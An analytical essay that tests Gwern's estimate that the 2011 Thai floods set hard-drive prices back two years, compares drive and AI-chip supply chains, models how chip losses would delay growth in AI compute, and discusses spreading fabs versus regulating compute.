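Drive shipments had grown almost every year since the 1970s, but they peaked in 2010 and then declined, partly because people were buying fewer desktop PCs. Weak demand usually lowers prices at first, but over a longer period it can raise them, because makers have to spread the cost of factories and research over fewer drives.

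In a 2017 report quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, Backblaze wondered whether demand had also changed because consumers had decided that four terabytes was enough. In 2011, three-terabyte drives had become cheaper per gigabyte than two-terabyte drives within a few months. By the time of the report, six-terabyte drives had been on sale for at least three years and still cost more per gigabyte than four-terabyte ones. Weak demand for larger drives may be part of the explanation, but the same pattern would appear if they were simply harder to make. Total demand for storage was also still growing, because cloud companies and archives were buying hard drives in bulk. Falling PC sales probably made the slowdown somewhat worse, but they would have done so even without the flood.

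### How firm is the two-year estimate?

Gwern estimated a two-year setback by assuming that prices would otherwise have halved in a year. The slower trends that Rosenthal describes give a longer setback. The table repeats the calculation for several rates of decline, using the $51 that Gwern paid for 1.5 terabytes and the $100 that the same capacity cost a year later. The setback is the number of years it would take for the price to fall from $100 to the expected price at each rate.

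| Assumed yearly fall in price | Expected price in March 2012 | Actual price compared with expected | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Gwern) | $25.50 | 3.9 times | 2.0 years |
| 40% | $30.60 | 3.3 times | 2.3 years |
| 30% | $35.70 | 2.8 times | 2.9 years |
| 20% | $40.80 | 2.5 times | 4.0 years |

A slower trend makes the setback look longer, even though the drive is less overpriced relative to that trend. At 20% a year, the floods seem to have set progress back four years, twice Gwern's figure, but only because each year brings much less progress. If the industry was already slowing down in 2011, counting lost years overstates the damage.

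A bigger problem is that the earlier price was a bargain and the later one came from the shortage. The later price works out to 6.7 cents per gigabyte, slightly more than the highest average Backblaze paid during the crisis.

Backblaze's records are a better basis for the same estimate. The company paid as much in September 2013 as in September 2011, so it was two years behind whatever price trend one assumes. Gwern's number was therefore about right for a large buyer in late 2013. It is hard to tell how much of that delay the floods caused, because the mergers and the problems with density came in the same two years.

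### What the floods can explain

The floods clearly caused a temporary loss of output, which the factories had largely made up within a year.

The floods caused a temporary rise in prices. In their 2019 slides, Igami and Uetake estimated that drives cost about 30% more during the flood period than the price of the disks inside them would normally imply, or 73% more after also accounting for PC sales. Prices stayed high after output recovered, partly because PC makers had signed annual contracts during the shortage. Backblaze thought the effects continued into 2013, though by then the mergers may have caused some of the increase.

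The floods are much harder to blame for the lasting slowdown in price declines. If Backblaze's prices had kept falling at their pre-flood rate of 30% a year, they would have reached their November 2022 level in late 2014, so the two-year delay had grown to eight years. By 2022 the company was paying nearly 18 times the price implied by that trend. The original two-year delay accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of about nine built up after September 2013, when the factories had long been open and the flood-year contracts had expired.

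In 2012 Rosenthal blamed the floods, along with the lack of competition, for a "major increase in margins", which he expected to slow the fall in prices further. This explanation is plausible for the first year or two. High margins after that need another explanation, and the mergers the makers had agreed to before the floods provide one.

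## Does a hard-drive shortage tell us anything about AI chips?

Gwern's argument was about chips, so the floods support it only if chip making resembles drive making. Analysts at iSuppli attributed the slow recovery of drive prices partly to long contracts that bound PC makers and partly to mergers that left two companies dominant. A sceptic could say these causes are specific to the drive business and ignore the floods when thinking about processors.

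Gwern answers this objection in a footnote to *Slowing Moore's Law*. He argues that nobody, least of all an outsider, can know which quirks will matter until a disruption happens. Processor makers also have long-term contracts, and Intel was then the dominant company. Chip making must have its own quirks, even if they differ from those of hard drives.

He is right that the case's quirks are no reason to dismiss it. IDC's analyst was praising the drive industry's resilience in the same month that the industry ran short of motors. But the same argument would apply to any industry, even a sturdy one, and it doesn't show how serious the undiscovered weak points are. Some surprises are also good, as when chipmakers found plenty of substitutes within a week of the 1993 resin fire. The long contracts are an odd example of fragility, since they kept prices high through 2012 but didn't stop anyone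 from making drives.

### How the two industries compare

Hard drives and AI chips both come from very few companies. Three companies still make all the world's hard drives. Nvidia and a handful of others design the main AI processors, but nearly all of them depend on TSMC to manufacture the chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Most AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Thailand made 40–45% of the world's hard drives in 2011, and the floods reached only about half of that production. Taiwan makes a much larger share of the most advanced processors, so judged by location alone, AI chips look more exposed than hard drives were.

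A wrecked fab would also take longer to replace than a hard-drive factory. Western Digital produced a drive in one of its flooded buildings after 46 days. An analyst quoted by Gwern says that a silicon wafer, the disc on which a fab makes its chips, may spend eight to 12 weeks in processing. A fab that lost only its unfinished wafers could therefore need more than 46 days to ship again. Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues (2023) write in *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* that adding or changing production takes several years.

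TSMC could probably pay to replace a lost fab, but it would still have to wait for the building and for ASML's machines. Gwern doubted that the company could survive losing a fab or two, at a time when a new one cost about eight months of its revenue. He has since added an estimate of more than $32 billion for a plant due in 2028. But TSMC (2025) expected at least $25 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2025 alone, so even that plant would cost less than four months' revenue.

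Chips have fewer substitutes than hard drives. In 2011 Backblaze could at least switch to other brands of drive. Kanungo and colleagues point out that a chip usually meets only one kind of demand, so spare chips of one type don't help customers who need another. A company that wants to move production of a processor from TSMC to Samsung has to redesign much of it, and one that switches from Nvidia's chips to a rival's has to adapt its software.

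In one respect, a company's existing stock protects it better against a shortage of chips than against a shortage of hard drives. Drives fill up, so a company that keeps more data every month needs more drives every month. Processors can do new work until they wear out, so an AI company that received no new chips for a year could go on training and running models with the ones it had.

### Recent shocks to chip supply

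On 21 January 2025, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southern Taiwan. TSMC evacuated staff and halted production at its central and southern sites. The quake may have affected up to 20,000 unfinished wafers, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*. TSMC found no structural damage to its fabs and put its losses from the quake and its aftershocks at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, less than 2% of its revenue for that month. It expected quarterly revenue near the bottom of its forecast range of $25–25.8 billion and left its outlook for the year unchanged. In its annual report, TSMC put its losses from earthquakes in April 2024 at about NT$3 billion.

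This is a good record for a company in an earthquake zone, but it is weak evidence of how the company would fare in a disaster big enough to wreck a fab. The drive industry's record in Thailand probably looked good in 2010 too. TSMC warns in the same report that damage to its fabs or its suppliers' plants could reduce its capacity and cause it to lose important customers.

Accidents elsewhere have cost more. Kanungo and colleagues list several from around 2021. Samsung's chip plant in Texas lost $286–357 million and about 71,000 wafers in a winter storm, a fire cost the Japanese chipmaker Renesas $171 million, and a power cut at one of TSMC's older fabs cost $28–35 million. They put the loss from the surge in demand that began in 2020 at $60 billion, roughly 80 times the total for the storms, fires and power cut. The comparison is rough, because a figure that large probably includes sales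 lost by the chipmakers' customers, but unexpected demand still seems to have done far more damage than accidents.

### A second drive shortage, without a flood

Hard drives have since become scarce again. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price by September 2026 because AI data centres needed so much storage. No event comparable to the floods had shut down factories.

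The price of a 30-terabyte hard drive rose from $495 to $1,216 in a year, according to an index kept by the storage company VDURA and reported in August 2026 in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. VDURA sells systems that combine hard drives with flash storage, so it has an interest in how hard-drive and flash prices compare, and it has already revised one of its earlier flash prices sharply upwards. If VDURA's hard-drive price is right, a gigabyte cost 4.1 cents, only slightly less than Backblaze paid just before the floods 15 years earlier.

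This second shortage is a useful check on Gwern's two-year calculation. If prices halve every year, as he assumed, a $495 drive should have cost about $248 a year later. It actually cost $1,216, nearly five times as much, which is a setback of 2.3 years by his method. That is longer than the setback he blamed on the floods, even though no factory had flooded this time. At the slower 13% a year that Backblaze's prices have followed since 2017, the same method gives a setback of more than seven years.

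Seagate's drives were still getting cheaper to make while buyers paid more than twice as much for them, so the company had clearly not lost seven years of progress. In the quarter that ended on 2 October 2026, its revenue was 61% higher than a year earlier and its cost of revenue only 13% higher, according to 鲍 (2026), in *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%，自由现金流、毛利率齐创纪录新高*, a report from a Chinese financial news site. Its gross margin reached 57%, compared with 31.6% in the 2011 shortage. According to the same site's account of the company's call with investors (鲍, 2026, *希捷电话会*), an analyst asked why Seagate's cost per terabyte was falling by only a mid-single-digit percentage, when it used to fall by 15%, and the finance chief blamed more expensive parts from suppliers.

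A jump in price is evidence that supply cannot expand quickly, not that plants are easily lost. When output is nearly fixed for a year or two, prices rise sharply whether a flood removes a third of the drives or data centres try to buy far more of them than usual. Gwern could learn from the 2011 price rise that the world had no spare drive factories, but he needed other evidence to estimate how likely those factories were to flood or how much technical progress a flood would destroy.

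Part of the rigidity in supply is deliberate. Seagate limits its capital spending to 4–6% of revenue and plans to increase the storage it ships by about 25% a year by fitting more data onto each disk, not by making more drives. It has promised most of its high-capacity data-centre drives to customers until 2028, and some until 2030. Buyers without such contracts pay spot prices. Ordinary drives have also run short because the makers serve data centres first, and by June 2026 contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row, according to TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026).

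Switching to flash does not help much. In VDURA's index, flash cost 18.6 times as much per terabyte as a hard drive by August 2026, up from about seven times a year earlier. Flash is made in fabs, so its price is also the closest thing here to direct evidence about chips. According to TrendForce surveys cited by Tom's Hardware, contract prices for flash rose by 55–60%, 70–75% and 10–15% in the first three quarters of 2026, which together roughly tripled the price. After the power cuts at Samsung in 2007 and Toshiba in 2010, flash prices rose by about 10% at most.

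### How long would lost chips delay AI?

Delay is easier to measure with quantities than with prices. Suppose the world's installed AI compute would triple in a year, from 1 to 3, so the year's new chips add 2. If an accident destroys a quarter of those new chips, the stock ends the year at 2.5. A stock that triples every year takes about two months to grow from 2.5 to 3, so AI compute is about two months behind. If the accident destroys half the new chips, the stock ends the year at 2 and is 4.4 months behind.

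In general, if the stock would have grown by a factor *g* and the accident destroys a fraction *f* of the new chips, the delay in years is ln(*g* / (*g* − *f*(*g* − 1))) / ln *g*. Tripling is a round number, but the table shows that the delay hardly depends on the growth factor. The 13% column assumes that chips suffer the same proportional loss as hard drives did in the floods, when the industry lost about 88 million drives, or 13% of a year's demand.

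| Growth in the year without the accident | 13% of new chips lost | 25% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1.2 months | 2.3 months | 5.0 months |
| Tripling | 1.0 month | 2.0 months | 4.4 months |
| Quadrupling | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | 4.1 months |

A disaster as bad for AI chips as the 2011 floods were for hard drives would therefore delay the growth of AI compute by about a month. The delay may be even shorter. Drive makers prioritized their biggest customers in both 2011 and 2026, and AI companies are now among the biggest customers for advanced chips. Phone and PC makers would probably absorb some of the AI companies' loss.

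If production returns to its planned level the following year, the delay shrinks even if the factories never make up the lost chips, because those chips become a tiny part of a much larger total. After losing a quarter of one year's chips, the stock would reach 8.5 in the second year instead of 9, which is 19 days behind, and a year later the gap would be six days.

The delay lasts if the lost capacity is never restored. If a quarter of planned output were lost every year while the rest grew on schedule, AI compute would end up about three months behind schedule. If the accident also delayed construction of the next fabs, all later growth would be delayed by the same amount of time. Slower growth would be worse. If the stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of tripling, it would fall another two months behind every year. Storage prices followed this last pattern after 2011.

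Gwern mentions a war over Taiwan as something the world may not have prepared for. Such a war could still stop most new AI chips for years, and the stock of compute would then barely grow until other countries had built replacement fabs. But that conclusion is based on where the fabs are and how long they take to build, so the 2011 floods in Thailand don't strengthen it.

### Spreading the factories or regulating them

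The obvious response for countries and companies that depend on AI chips is to spread production. In Kanungo and colleagues' model, drawing chips from several independent sources nearly halves a chip company's losses from unreliable supply. But somebody has to pay for the extra plants. Even Western Digital rebuilt on the estates that had flooded, so companies may not spread out very far unless governments pay them to.

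State-owned plants are not an easy alternative. Gwern quotes a 2003 warning by Lieberman that a fab built by the Pentagon would be out of date within a generation or two of chips if the best research moved to China along with manufacturing.

People who want governments to control AI see an advantage in chipmaking being concentrated in a few enormous plants, which are much easier to inspect than thousands of programmers. The 2025 proposal for an international agreement on superintelligence relies on this. Berglas had earlier compared chips to nuclear fuel. He argued that a crude bomb is relatively easy to design once a country has the fuel, but that the fuel is hard enough to make that governments can control it.

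Spreading production would weaken this kind of control, though perhaps less than it seems. Building plants farther apart protects supply from earthquakes, but an agreement depends on how many governments have plants on their territory and whether they all sign. New fabs in the United States, Japan or Germany make chip supply safer without adding a country that is likely to refuse. China is a harder case, because although every leading fab was in the United States or an allied country when Gwern wrote, he cited a Chinese chip designer who expected to match Intel by about 2031.

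The floods were temporary, so they are weak evidence that governments could control compute. An agreement to slow AI would have to limit the growth of compute year after year, and no accident has tested whether governments could do that.

In a 2012 forum discussion, some of Gwern's readers thought that markets would defeat any attempt to slow chip making. One argued that destroying a fab might bankrupt its owner but would not deter new investors as long as chips remained profitable. Another thought that many customers would pay several times the normal price if they had to, and that this would be enough to support the industry. Gwern partly agreed. He expected attacks on one region's fabs to delay progress by years rather than decades, because companies would rebuild elsewhere and expand their remaining plants.

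On prices, the 2026 drive shortage supports those who read the 2011 floods as evidence of fragile supply. 龙 reports in *希捷电话会* that Seagate's chief executive said in July that customers were paying more than the contract price for extra drives. The evidence on rebuilding is mixed. Seagate has refused to add factories despite record margins, but Western Digital is investing more, and Toshiba announced in October that it would spend 60 billion yen and planned to double its capacity. Seagate's shares fell more than 10% before trading opened on the day of Toshiba's announcement, presumably because investors expected the new factories to bring prices down.

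High prices would do less to restore supply restricted by regulation than supply cut by a flood. Investors might be eager to pay for new fabs, but they would need a government willing to let them build.
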